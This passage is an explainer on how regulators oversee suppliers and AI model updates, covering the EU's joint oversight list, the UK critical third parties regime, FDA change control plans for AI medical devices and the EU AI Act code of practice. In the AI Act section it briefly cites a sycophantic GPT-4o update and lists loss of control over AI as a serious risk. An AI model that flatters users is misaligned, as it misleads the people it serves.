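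When officials discussed the list in Paris on 2 December 2026, it still included no company that only makes AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but he gave no timetable, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Supervisors can examine Amazon's cloud, where some customers use Claude, but they have no such direct power over Anthropic's decisions to change the model unless Anthropic is added to the list.

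The United Kingdom has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial companies at once. According to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, the regime rests on a 2023 law and rules in force since January 2025, but it bound no suppliers until 13 July 2026, when the Treasury's designation of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies took effect. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

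These nine suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). Under the regulators' rules, a supplier must also assess, test and approve a change before making it, and make it in a way that keeps the risk of an incident suitably low. For a large service that could well mean a staged rollout, but the supplier chooses the method.

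Microsoft had been under the British regime for four months when Microsoft 365 failed in November. The outage doesn't show that the regime failed, because oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, which may not include email, and the faulty change had already gone through a staged rollout. As in the EU, none of the companies on the British list is purely an AI developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to add specific AI companies as banks use AI more, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

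The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to AI medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. A significant change normally needs a new review. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. It could retrain a program that reads scans, as long as the program still finds at least a set share of tumours.

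The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and has authorised devices that include them. A plan should explain how updates will reach users. A manufacturer could propose releasing updates in stages, but the guidance doesn't require it. The method suits products with one task and an agreed measure of success. A general chatbot has neither, so its developer would find such a plan hard to write.

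The EU AI Act covers the general-purpose models behind such chatbots, and its duties for their providers have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks for as long as the model is on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused to sign. If a signatory deliberately changes one of these models so much that the last risk assessment may no longer hold, it must complete a new one before releasing the change.

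The code gives staged access, which starts with vetted users and widens as monitoring results come in, as one example of a safety measure, but providers may choose others. The code focuses on very large risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. An instruction that makes a programming tool slightly worse would almost certainly not require a new assessment, and even the sycophantic GPT-4o might not have required one. The European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, so the Act has had little time to affect how providers release updates.

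Regulators may also decide that some updates should arrive sooner. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested at the Paris event that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing security patches, because AI is helping people find vulnerabilities faster. A bank with 24 hours to install a patch could not wait a week to see whether other companies' computers crashed, so it would depend more on the supplier to test the patch and release it in stages.
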